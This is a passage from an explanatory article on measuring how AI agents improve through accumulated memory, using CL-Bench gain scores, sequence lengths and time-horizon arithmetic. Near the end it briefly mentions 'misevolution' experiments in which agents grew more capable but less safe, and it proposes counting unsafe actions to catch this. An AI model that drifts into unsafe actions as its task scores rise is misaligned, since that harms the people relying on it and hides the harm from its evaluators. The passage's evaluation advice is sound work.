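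But within CL-Bench, more capable models did not reliably gain more. With the full history, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, though that difference could be due to chance. IBM's experiments suggested that the best amount of memory depends on the model, so a gain score probably describes a particular combination of model and harness. The leaderboard has no results for models released since the spring of 2026, and Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for comparison.

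CL-Bench's sequences are also too short to represent months of use. The longest has 120 problems, and at ten releases a day the shop's agent would handle that many in 12 days. Some of the damage from consolidation appeared only after many more updates. Even within a short sequence, an average doesn't show whether the gain is rising or falling. An average gain of 0.25 could come from an agent whose gain rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, or from one whose gain falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 as its notes go out of date. The second agent will soon be worse than if it had never learned anything, so a developer needs to plot gain over time.

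A capability score can't distinguish those two agents, because it describes both as they were before they started. The difference can be large. The agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.46 succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks. If its memory raises that rate to 60% and β stays the same, its horizon grows to about 22 hours. If bad notes lower the success rate to 40%, the horizon falls to about 6.5 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each change equals a little over three months of progress in AI models.

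A developer can test for this by adding a fresh agent to the comparison suggested above between the current agent and one from several weeks earlier. Including unrelated tasks would show whether the notes interfere with work they weren't meant for.

However, gain measures improvement only in what the benchmark scores. CL-Bench scores correct answers, accurate forecasts and efficient work, all of which a program can check. If experience makes an agent better at its tasks but less safe, as happened in the misevolution experiments, its gain will still be positive. Comparing the number of unsafe actions by the fresh and experienced agents can reveal this harm.
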